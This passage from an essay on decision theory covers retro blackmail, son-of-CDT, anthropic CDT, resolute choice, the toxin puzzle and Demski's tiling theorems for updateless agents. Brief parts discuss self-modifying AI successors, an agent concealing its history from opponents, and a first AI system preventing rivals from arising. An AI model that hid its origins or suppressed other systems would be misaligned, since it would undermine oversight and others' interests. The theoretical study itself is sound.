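Soares and Fallenstein argue that doing badly in old Newcomb-like problems matters even if the agent does well in all the new ones, because anybody who has its original source code can put it into an old problem at any time. In their retro blackmail case, as in the earlier threat, a trading program must pay $100 million or lose $150 million to a virus, but this time the researcher works from the program's original code. After she obtains the code, and before she decides about the virus, the program can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. She knows this and takes it into account.

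Programs that take the opportunity lose nothing, because the researcher can tell from their original code that they will patch themselves and refuse, so she never releases the virus. Programs that pass up the patch lose $100 million.

A CDT agent passes it up. In its causal model, the researcher bases her decision on a separate instance of the original code, whose behaviour the agent cannot affect. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, then look like this:

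| | The modelled instance skips the patch, so the virus comes | The modelled instance installs the patch, so no virus comes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the patch | 100 | 0 |
| Agent installs the patch | 150 | 0 |

Skipping the patch is never worse and sometimes saves $50 million. If q is the probability that the modelled instance skips it, the agent expects to lose $100 million × q without the patch and $150 million × q with it, so it should be willing to pay anything below $50 million × q to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently be certain that the instance will skip the patch, depending on how one draws the causal graph. In that case q is 1, and the agent would pay $49 million to avoid a patch that would have protected it. When the virus arrives, it also pays the $100 million, which leaves it $149 million poorer than a program that accepted the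 patch for free.

Offering the patch before the theft would not help, because the researcher will get the original code anyway, and the agent cannot change what that code contains by patching itself now. Having the agent choose whole policies by their causal effects would not help either, since the updateless variant of CDT also pays. The agent would accept the patch, as in the earlier blackmail case, if the researcher worked from its present code. The weakness therefore applies only against parties who reason from an early version of the agent, though early versions of software may be easy to obtain.

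### Is son-of-CDT a definite algorithm?

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued about how far this weakness extends. Cohen thought it more than 99% likely that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would turn out well for humanity. He accepted that it would soon stop being a CDT agent, but he was prepared to trust a successor it chose to hand power to.

Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. As responder, a CDT agent accepts even one cent, since that is better than nothing. As proposer, it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent if the responder is certain to refuse anything less. An LDT agent that can predict this has a strong reason to refuse any offer below $9.99 from a CDT agent.

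For comparison, nobody has derived from first principles what two LDT agents would do. Arbital reports a suggestion that each would accept any offer it considered fair, say $5, and would reject lower offers just often enough that they earn the proposer less than a fair one. For example, it might accept $4 with 83% probability, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would expect $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an even split.

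Cohen asked why a CDT agent that could modify itself freely would not foresee this and replace itself with something unexploitable before any rival existed. Yudkowsky replied that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt. It would have simulated the CDT agent's choice of successor and decided to refuse anything below $9.99 from whatever the CDT agent built. The CDT agent would foresee the refusals but see no way to influence them, so it would build a successor that offered $9.99. On this account, a CDT agent and all its descendants lose every contest of commitments against an LDT agent.

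Yudkowsky's result requires the CDT agent to be at least 99.8% sure that the LDT agent will turn down $5 and go home with nothing. Suppose the CDT agent can build either a successor that gives in or one that never offers more than $5, and let r be the probability that the LDT agent will adapt to the successor it actually meets and take the $5. Giving in is worth $0.01 and holding out is worth $5 × r, so holding out is better whenever r is above 0.2%. An LDT agent might be able to make its refusal predictable enough, and it has a reason to, since refusing benefits it only if the CDT agent foresees the refusal. But if the CDT agent modifies itself years before any LDT agent exists, it is hard to see how it could be so confident.

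Cohen also asked which agents would count as the CDT agent's sons. A CDT agent's actions affect every agent that comes into existence later, even if only indirectly. An LDT agent that exploited every agent affected in this way would have to exploit nearly everyone, because at least one human being has already followed CDT. If it treated some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Cohen concluded that son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", depending on what adversaries the CDT agent expects. Yudkowsky maintained that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents should arrive at it in much the same way.

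Linda Linsefors pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the LDT agent knows where its opponent came from. A successor would escape exploitation if it modified itself in the right way and hid its history, either by posing as an agent that had always used LDT or by leaving its origin in doubt. But the clause about old correlations would reveal that origin to anyone who could read the successor's code. A successor that expected its code to be read might be better off without the clause, which would make it behave more like an FDT agent.

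Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cohen comes from not separating the rule from the policy it produces. Yudkowsky was right that the formula for son-of-CDT is definite. But the formula's inputs include the agent's beliefs at the time of modification, so Cohen was also right that agents with different expectations about their adversaries will install different policies. For example, two CDT agents could both follow the formula exactly, yet only one of them might give in to hard bargainers.

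The 7am summary is less secure than the formula because it holds only for fair problems, in which other parties respond to how the agent behaves and not to its reasons. A CDT agent that expected somebody to read its code tomorrow and reward only the alphabetical rule, and expected little else of importance, would install that rule today. The resulting agent would follow neither LDT nor CDT on any problem. The bargaining case may also be unfair in this sense. If an LDT agent refuses $5 from a CDT agent's successor but accepts $5 from another agent that behaves identically, it is responding to the successor's origin. Yudkowsky could answer that the LDT agent is responding to behaviour, namely the CDT agent's earlier choice of what to build.

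The two men's practical views were fairly similar. Yudkowsky thought a CDT agent might serve as a first advanced AI system if it had a limited task, considered only a narrow range of possibilities and could not freely modify itself. Cohen's fallback was that a sufficiently powerful first system would prevent rivals from arising, so its weakness against them would not matter. He acknowledged that relying on this would concede much of the argument.

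### Believing that one may be the prediction

So far the CDT agent has assumed that it is the real agent and that the prediction happens outside it. If the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent, that assumption may be unjustified. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far a CDT agent can justify the "ex ante optimal" policy, the one that looks best in advance, by allowing for the possibility that it is the simulation.

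Suppose a perfectly accurate predictor simulates the agent once, and the agent gives equal credence to being the simulation and being real. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the second box for the real agent. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so an agent using CDT takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so at any credence above 1 in 1,001 in being the simulation, as long as a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

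Less accurate predictors make the credences harder to settle. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the second box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. An agent facing the boxes could then be in any of three situations: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Under "Generalised Thirding", credence in a situation should be proportional to the expected number of times it occurs, so each gets a third. One-boxing is then better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

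The figure can also be calculated from what each policy is worth in advance. One-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The agent faces the choice once after heads and twice after tails, or 1.5 times on average, and $499,000 divided by 1.5 is $332,667. When credences are set this way, the advantage that CDT assigns to an act is proportional to how much a small shift in policy towards that act would improve the agent's prospects, as judged in advance. No small shift improves on the policy that is best in advance, so a CDT agent that expects to follow that policy has no reason to depart from it.

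To find out how widely this works, Cooper and colleagues describe each other party by a dependence function, which takes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts and returns the probabilities with which the other party acts. They obtain three conditions of decreasing strictness:

- One can model the other party exactly, as running some number of simulations and acting on the results, if and only if the function is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients.
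- If the function is differentiable, suitable credences exist even where no exact model does, and the best advance policy is always among those a CDT agent with these credences would accept.
- If the function is only continuous, one can approximate the problem ever more closely with simulations, and some sequence of policies that CDT accepts in the approximations approaches the best advance policies.

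All three results also require each party to randomise afresh at every choice. Cooper and colleagues show that neither this assumption nor continuity can be dropped. For some problems with a discontinuous dependence function, no reasonable theory of where one might be leads the agent to the best advance policy. A theory is reasonable here if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, regards its act as making the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise. Discontinuity arises even in the original Newcomb's problem, where the predictor leaves the second box empty if she expects the agent to randomise, so a tiny departure from certain one-boxing can cost the agent the whole million.

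Even where the conditions hold, CDT accepts the best advance policy but may accept others too. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. One can model this as Theodora running three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and following the majority five times out of six. There are then six simulations in all and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation.

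With those beliefs, CDT accepts three policies: cooperating with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 in advance; cooperating with probability about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and always defecting, worth about 2.08. The first is the best policy available to Dorothea and the second is the worst. If she starts out expecting to follow the worst one, her beliefs and her theory give her no reason to switch.

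These beliefs could also change what a CDT agent installs. In the retro blackmail case, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the program or the researcher's model of the program. Suppose it also expects to skip the patch. Installing the patch would then save $100 million if the agent is the model, by preventing the virus, and cost $50 million if the agent is the program. The expected gain is $25 million, so it installs the patch. It would do the same with any credence above one third that it is the model. The same reasoning removes the motive for the 7am exception, at least against predictors who run simulations, because an agent about to write the exception might be inside the simulation that the predictor ran at 6am.

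The beliefs are hard to justify when the predictor does not simulate anyone. The predictor might judge from the agent's genes, or from a record of how similar agents behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is bound to act as it does, whatever that thing is made of. A causal decision theorist can reasonably ask why she should think she might be an entry in a table of statistics. Ordinary observation can also undermine the beliefs. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours, each can look down and see which twin she is, and CDT then recommends defecting unless she still gives some credence to being the other one.

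The paper also measures success by a standard that CDT agents do not share. Its best advance policy is best in the evidential sense, which matches the causal sense only if the policy is evaluated early enough for all the dependence to be causal. No CDT agent can evaluate it that early if the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed. CDT does not require the agent to adopt credences that would change its mind, and an agent that assigns zero probability to being the prediction will keep writing the exception into its successor.

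## Resolute choice and the authority of earlier plans

A CDT agent that wants its later self to leave money behind must first change the payoffs, its code, or its beliefs about whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Philosophers who write about human planning have proposed a simpler remedy, in which an agent can treat having adopted a good plan as reason enough to carry it out, as long as nothing unexpected has happened.

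### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Take Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and add an earlier choice. In the morning, before the predictor makes her forecast, the agent can pay $10,000 for a lock that will keep the $1,000 box shut. In the afternoon it sees what both boxes hold. If it has no lock, it takes either the million-dollar box alone, full or empty, or both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time. To keep the decision tree small, suppose that the agent takes the same boxes whatever it sees in them. In the morning, the possible paths have these expected values:

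- Buy the lock and take one box: $990,000 − $10,000 = $980,000
- Decline the lock and take one box: $990,000
- Decline the lock and take both boxes: $11,000

By the afternoon the contents are in plain view, and both CDT and EDT value taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

Under myopic choice, an agent picks whichever plan looks best at the moment without considering whether it will carry the plan out. In the morning it declines the lock, intending to take one box, but in the afternoon it recalculates and takes both. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent averages $11,000.

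Sophisticated choice works backwards from the end of the decision tree. The agent predicts that without a lock it would take both boxes, so it rules out "decline the lock and take one box" as unachievable. It then prefers $980,000 to $11,000 and buys the lock. If no lock were for sale, it would do no better than the myopic agent, though it would know in advance that it would take both boxes.

A resolute agent picks the best plan in the morning and carries it out. It declines the lock, takes one box and averages $990,000, which is $10,000 more than the sophisticated agent, because it can keep to its plan without the lock.

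Resolute choice is a decision procedure in its own right, not CDT or EDT with added willpower. Meacham points out that willpower would not help an agent that keeps to either theory. If the agent's plan agrees with the theory, it would have done the same things without willpower. If the plan conflicts with the theory, an agent that carries it out is no longer following the theory.

### Plans and assurances

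Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he holds that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, which need not mean always choosing the act that best serves them. In the example above, an agent that chooses this way at every step ends up with less than a resolute agent, or has to pay for a lock.

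Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, reaches a similar view by asking how an agent could sincerely promise help it will later have no interest in giving. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Suppose each gets 5 from harvesting alone, 8 if they harvest both farms together, and 10 from getting help without returning it. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, he does better by not helping her. She can work this out, so she doesn't help him, and each of them harvests alone and gets 5.

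She would help if he sincerely assured her that he would return the favour. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so an insincere assurance would fail. But he can't sincerely assure her that he will do something if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to. Gauthier's solution is for the farmer to compare whole courses of action. He can choose to give the assurance and keep it, which is worth 8, or to give none, which is worth 5. He may give a sincere assurance and later break it, which is worth 10, but he can't choose that combination in advance, because choosing to give the assurance includes intending to keep it. His reason for helping is that helping is part of the best course he could have chosen.

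An objector might accept this as a reason to help but say that the farmer will have a better reason to stay at home when the time comes. A rational farmer would know this now, so he could not sincerely give the assurance. The objector might instead suggest that the reasons change in strength, so that the farmer has more reason to keep the assurance today but will have more reason to break it in two weeks. Gauthier answers that the farmer can foresee this too. To be sincere today, he has to expect that the reason for helping will still be stronger when the time comes to help.

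Parfit (2001) observes that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break one's word. Gauthier replied that people are too easy to read for this to work reliably. This empirical claim will be false of some people, but in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging it is stipulated that the agent can be read reliably.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a harder case. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by 10am. You keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

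Most people would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. If you expect to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink. The contract rules out outside incentives, such as arranging that, if you don't drink, a hitman will kill you or all your assets will go to a political party you dislike. It also rules out hypnotism and forgetting the facts.

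Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and he thinks an intention to act needs reasons for the act itself, much as a belief needs evidence. McClennen and Gauthier disagree that you have no reason to drink. If a day of illness is as bad as losing $5,000, then planning to drink and doing so is worth $995,000, while a clear-headed agent's only alternative is not to form the intention, which is worth nothing. They therefore hold that it is rational to adopt the plan, and that rationality then requires you to drink.

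Many philosophers think that last step refutes the view. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both men on the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement that drinking the toxin is rational, and contrasts this with Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer. The self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worthwhile, yet the top settings are excruciating. Nearly everyone agrees that he should stop somewhere.

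Michael Bratman's theory of planning suggests why the cases feel different. He holds that a rational planner should normally avoid changing a plan in ways it will later regret. The self-torturer will regret abandoning his plan to stop at a low setting, but someone who has banked the million and poured the toxin away will have nothing to regret the next morning. A planner that kept only to plans it would regret breaking would therefore resist temptation but fail the scanner's test. Even philosophers who give plans authority can thus disagree about which plans have it.

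### Why an agent could settle on resolute choice

Suppose a resolute agent can replace its decision procedure on the morning before the predictor's forecast. It expects $990,000 if it keeps its current procedure, $980,000 if it switches to CDT or EDT with a lock, and $11,000 if it switches to either without one. It would also expect $990,000 from a procedure that always takes one box. Resolute choice is therefore a reflective fixed point here, because the agent gains nothing by switching to any of these.

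The resolute agent also keeps to its plan when an offer comes later. Suppose that in the afternoon, when the agent can see the million, somebody offers to turn it back into a CDT agent. A fresh calculation would favour accepting, since the CDT agent would pick up another $1,000. The resolute agent refuses because it treats changes to its own procedure like any other act the plan covers, and accepting would break the plan.

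So far, the agent has needed neither a lock nor FDT's account of what would differ if a computation had a different output. It can still evaluate plans as CDT or EDT would, and has changed only how much authority it gives a plan after adopting it. But it keeps the limits of the theory it plans by. If it plans by CDT and first hears of Newcomb's problem after the forecast, its best plan is to take both boxes, and it follows that plan. An agent that plans by EDT and has not yet seen inside the boxes plans to take only one.

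### Plans the agent never made

Resolute choice and UDT often recommend the same act. If Omega explains counterfactual mugging before it scans the agent or tosses the coin, a resolute agent sees that a policy of paying has an expected value of $450. It adopts that policy and hands over $100 if the coin lands heads, as a UDT agent would.

The resolute agent and the UDT agent act differently if they first hear of the game after the coin has landed heads. The resolute agent has no earlier plan about Omega to carry out, and the best plan it can make now is to refuse. The UDT agent pays, because it reasons from its prior rather than from an earlier plan, so it doesn't matter whether it had ever thought about Omega. Son-of-CDT also pays if it was already running when Omega made the scan, because its formula covers every later observation, including those its maker never imagined.

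A resolute agent could narrow the gap by adopting one general plan in advance. In any situation it has not considered, it will do what it would have planned had it considered the situation earlier. It must also decide how much earlier. If it imagines planning on the day it adopts the general plan, it will behave much like son-of-CDT or its evidential counterpart, but if it imagines planning before it had learned anything, it will come close to UDT.

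Meacham's cohesive decision theory dispenses with the adopted plan altogether. The agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the start, whether or not it ever thought of binding itself. For a comprehensive strategy s, with its act for every possible decision problem, the "cohesive expected utility" is:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is the value of w by the agent's initial preferences, and ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition, causal or evidential, that it follows s. The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act that strategy lists for its present problem. The agent's present beliefs help define that problem but do not affect how it ranks strategies.

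In the late version of counterfactual mugging, a cohesive agent pays, provided its initial credences treat the coin as fair and Omega bases its prediction on a later scan. Meacham stresses that his theory, unlike those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It still differs from UDT in one respect, since applying it means supposing that an agent follows a strategy, while applying UDT means supposing that a computation has certain outputs wherever it runs.

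The theory needs an account of "initial". Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the credences the agent happened to have first. He prefers those it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, and he also mentions those of an ideal subject in the agent's position. A variant of the theory uses the agent's current preferences and averages over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been. (How much of its evidence an agent should ignore is a question for updateless theories generally.)

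Critics ask why an agent should do what looked reasonable at the start instead of what looks reasonable now. Meacham replies that if "reasonable now" means what standard decision theory recommends, the question assumes that theory is correct, and if it means what his own cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing it. But he admits that his theory has awkward results, such as implying that an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she expects to give in and drink.

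In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give plans far less authority. As causal decision theorists, they consider Satan's apple, where Eve is better off taking each piece but loses everything if she takes infinitely many. Suppose she plans to stop after a million pieces but cannot bind herself. When the next piece arrives, taking it is still better than refusing it, so in their view the plan does not help her. They compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and concerned only with Eve's interests. If no adviser can influence the others, each should recommend taking the piece.

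A plan can still matter through its effects. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who will win a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of an endless series of occasions. If forming the intention to do this at the start would make him more likely to do it, he is irrational not to form it. They would also welcome the ability to make oneself follow a plan without reconsidering it. But a rational agent may lack that ability, and they think it then suffers because it cannot bind itself, not because it is irrational.

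A resolute Eve who planned to stop after 100 pieces must stop. A cohesive Eve is permitted to stop. An Eve who follows Arntzenius and colleagues, and who cannot bind herself or influence her later choices, must take every piece. Meacham agrees that a rule is not at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding, but his own rule avoids this result.

### Whether an earlier self has any authority

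By the time a resolute agent carries out its plan, it has often already received the benefit. The million is in the bank, or the neighbour has brought in the crops. A critic can grant that the agent benefited from becoming one that keeps its plans, and still deny that keeping them is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Parfit's story of Moe, whose children a robber threatens to shoot unless he opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he invites the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has good reason to leave. Moe was rational to take the drug, but what he says under its influence is irrational. The critic thinks that the person drinking the toxin is like Moe after he takes the drug.

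On this view, rational people can't earn Kavka's million, just as poor liars can't profit from lying. Gauthier rejects the comparison because a lack of talent for deceit limits what a person can do, while rationality is a way of choosing among the things she can do. He thinks an account of someone's reasons is wrong if she reasons correctly from the aim that her life go well and predictably does worse by that aim than she could have. But he concedes that no account can guarantee that people who successfully act on their reasons will live the best lives they could, because they deliberate from changing points in time.

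A more radical objection denies that an agent's past has any special authority over its present choices. Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* defends time-slice rationality, on which the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is no different, for rational evaluation, from the relation between two people. Lenman's critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the book's central claim as "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that they concern how an agent is at a single time. Resolute choice conflicts with this claim because it requires an agent to follow its earlier plan. If an agent that planned to take one box takes both, its beliefs, preferences and act may be fully consistent at that moment, and its only fault is that it departed from the plan.

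DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses the time-slice view to argue against updateless theories. Those who defend paying in Parfit's hitchhiker often ask why an agent that would have paid for an elaborate device to make itself pay the driver should not just pay. DiGiovanni imagines instead that your mother finds you and the driver in the city. She values your survival as much as you do, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Your life is no longer at stake, so she has no reason to burn the money, and on the time-slice view your later self is in her position. Sharing the earlier self's values does not give the later self a reason to follow the earlier plan. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the later self also wants the million but can see whether it is there. The policy of taking one box is best only from the perspective of someone who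 does not yet know what the boxes contain, and DiGiovanni argues that insisting on that perspective assumes what the updateless theorist has to prove.

Defenders of planning have replied by explaining what plans are for. Bratman (2017) argues that people are planning agents with limited powers of thought. They use partial plans to organise their lives, which lets them govern themselves over time as well as at each moment. That is a good reason not to reopen every decision, but a weaker reason to drink the toxin, because reconsidering that plan takes a few seconds and the answer is obvious. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor*, makes a past decision's authority depend on whether the agent is warranted in believing that she would reach the same conclusion if she reconsidered. By that standard, the plan to drink has no authority in the afternoon.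 Bratman has also recently moved away from the idea that resolute agents act against their current preferences, and suggests that they may be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

These replies do not refute the time-slice view, but the view has less practical force for an agent that controls its own code than it does for people. DiGiovanni grants that an earlier self should bind its successor if it can, and that the later self has nothing left to decide when an intention really settles what happens next. The worry is about people who think they have committed themselves when they have only formed an intention, so it does not apply to a program that will execute its stored plan.

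The objection is harder to answer when no earlier self adopted the plan, and in some of DiGiovanni's examples no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the present one. Such cases count against UDT and cohesive decision theory more than against resolute choice, which requires that someone once made the plan. The time-slice view is still compatible with some features of FDT. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay describes a "time-slice FDT" that takes one box when the million-dollar box is opaque, as FDT does, but takes both when the boxes are transparent and refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands heads.

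### Whether sophisticated choice is also a fixed point

A sophisticated agent does not have to give up its theory in order to avoid the myopic agent's losses. It can keep the theory, predict its own later choices and plan around them. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, defends a view of this kind against an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed called Newcomb Insurance. One box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. After choosing, and before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether she was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

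| Plan | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is almost always right, so a sophisticated CDT agent knows that it will bet on her. Taking one box is then a stable choice, because an agent that has decided on it expects $125 and thinks that taking both would have brought $25. Yet whichever forecast she made, taking both boxes and betting against her would have paid $50 more. Ahmed concludes that CDT violates a principle of planning that has the same motivation as the standard case for two-boxing. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like somebody else's. He therefore doesn't think an agent can be criticized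 for missing a better-paying pair of acts when it could never choose both at once.

The agent's preferences do not change during this problem, and it learns nothing relevant between the two choices. A CDT agent that could settle both acts together after the forecast would still refuse to bet on the predictor. If it could also toss a coin whose outcome she cannot foresee, it could plan to choose the boxes by the toss and then bet against her. Schwarz values this plan at $75. At least under the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, which picks the most valuable of the stable choices, a sophisticated agent would still take one box and bet on the predictor. A resolute agent that planned by CDT would instead carry out the coin plan and expect $50 less.

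Before the forecast, the sophisticated agent has no reason to modify itself for this game either. If the predictor will foresee whatever plan the agent installs, the four plans are worth about $125, $75, $25 and −$25, in the table's order, and the agent will already follow the best one without modifying itself. Sophisticated choice is therefore a fixed point for an agent that expects only Newcomb Insurance.

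In the transparent-boxes problem, whether a sophisticated agent should keep its theory depends on what it costs to bind itself. If its only means of binding is the $10,000 lock, it buys the lock and keeps its theory. If the lock is free, keeping the theory and replacing it are both worth $990,000, so sophisticated choice is still one of the best options. But if the agent can rewrite its own code for free and the lock still costs $10,000, it expects $980,000 from remaining sophisticated and $990,000 from becoming resolute, so by its own backward reasoning it should install resolute choice for that problem.

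## Complete and partial updatelessness

A resolute agent keeps its procedure because it refuses to reconsider its plans. A UDT agent doesn't need to refuse, because it always uses the same prior and so gets the same answer each time it reconsiders which policy is best.

### Why a fixed prior gives no motive to change

A CDT agent replaces itself because its ranking of policies changes as it learns. A UDT agent ranks policies by their expected value under the prior, so later observations do not change the ranking. In counterfactual mugging, it values paying at $450 before the toss, after heads and ten years later. If somebody offers the agent a new procedure after heads that would follow a different policy, the agent compares the two policies using the same probabilities it used to choose the first. The first policy ranked highest under those probabilities, so the alternative can at best tie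 with it.

This argument makes four assumptions. Other parties must respond only to what the agent does, not to how it decides, or somebody could pay it to follow EDT. The prior must cover every observation the agent might make, or its policy will have gaps. The agent must be able to find the best policy without using up time or computing power, or it could gain by installing a procedure that uses less of them and chooses almost as well. And its preferences must stay the same.

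### Demski's theorems

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski turns the argument into theorems, presented as sketches. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is an "effective policy" that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will refuse to pay blackmailers. Its effective policy is to make the same movements with the iron, change nothing, and still refuse to pay. Demski's fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected value. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can do just as well by choosing the effective policy.

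Demski finds this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to leave some decisions until later, and its earlier self has to trust those decisions without knowing what they will be.

The other two theorems therefore concern UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, which chooses each act separately. An agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the coin-toss case with prizes of $10 and $20. It would then gain by switching to UDT 1.1, so a stability theorem has to exclude such cases.

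One of the theorems excludes them by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski concedes that the result depends too heavily on this assumption, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good.

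In the last theorem, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, and it concludes from this that they need no correction. The theorem has severe restrictions. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Installing a response must be worth exactly as much as already having it. The agent must also know how good its best later act will be before it knows which act that is. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed draft, tries to relax this last requirement by allowing an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns.

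These results show that UDT is in its own successor set, S(UDT), which is the weak condition for a fixed point. They allow ties, so a UDT agent might replace itself with a lookup table that lists the same acts. They don't show that agents with other decision theories would move towards UDT.

### A fixed point for every prior

Demski's first theorem holds for any prior that satisfies the fairness assumption. Suppose one UDT agent's prior gives Omega's coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and another's gives it a 95% chance. The first agent values paying at $450. The second values it at 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45, so it refuses. Each expects to lose by adopting the other's policy. They still disagree after seeing how the coin lands, because neither uses the result to rank policies. "UDT" therefore refers to a family of fixed points, as "son-of-CDT" does.

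Some members of the family behave strangely. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives equal weight to living on Earth and to living in a world run by lizards. The lizards approve of updating and reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to refuse offers like Omega's. If the reward is $1,000, paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $450 = $225 under the prior, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. The agent therefore refuses, even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard. If the lizard world had a prior probability of only 1%, the agent would still refuse for any reward above $44,550.

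An agent can't easily avoid this by ruling out odd worlds at the start. It needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many odd worlds. Demski concludes that the usual claim that UDT pays Omega depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else in the prior interferes.

### Ignoring some things and not others

A UDT agent ignores everything it has learned when it ranks policies, while a CDT or EDT agent ignores nothing. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, describes intermediate cases. An agent that might learn n pieces of information can commit in advance to ignoring any subset of them and stay free to update on the rest, which gives it 2ⁿ options.

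With three pieces of information, p, q and r, there are eight sets that an agent could ignore, which form the corners of a cube standing on one corner. The empty set is at the bottom, for the agent that updates on everything. Above it are {p}, {q} and {r}, then {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}, with {p, q, r}, complete updatelessness, at the top. Each of the cube's twelve edges joins two sets that differ by a single piece. Moving up an edge makes an agent more updateless, but {p} and {q} can't be ranked this way because each agent ignores something that the other takes into account. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice. Partially updateless agents therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale from CDT to UDT, and twenty pieces of information give more than a million possible sets.

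In counterfactual mugging, let p be how Omega's coin landed, q what some trial flips showed about the coin's bias, and r Omega's record of keeping its promises. Suppose the record is perfect, the trial flips suggest a fair coin, and the coin has landed heads. An agent at the empty set values paying at −$100 and refuses. Its neighbour at {p} ranks its options as if it had not seen the coin land, so it values paying at $450 and pays.

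Moving up another edge, from {p} to {p, q}, makes a difference only in some versions of the game. Demski's variant with trial flips shows why. Suppose, for simplicity, that the coin lands heads either 95% or 5% of the time, that both biases are equally likely beforehand, and that the trial flips have revealed the 95% coin.

- If Omega predicts what the agent would do after these same trial flips, both agents refuse. The {p} agent values paying at −$45. The {p, q} agent still weighs both coins equally, but it can choose a policy of paying only when the trial flips reveal the 5% coin. That policy is worth $472.50, against $450 for always paying.
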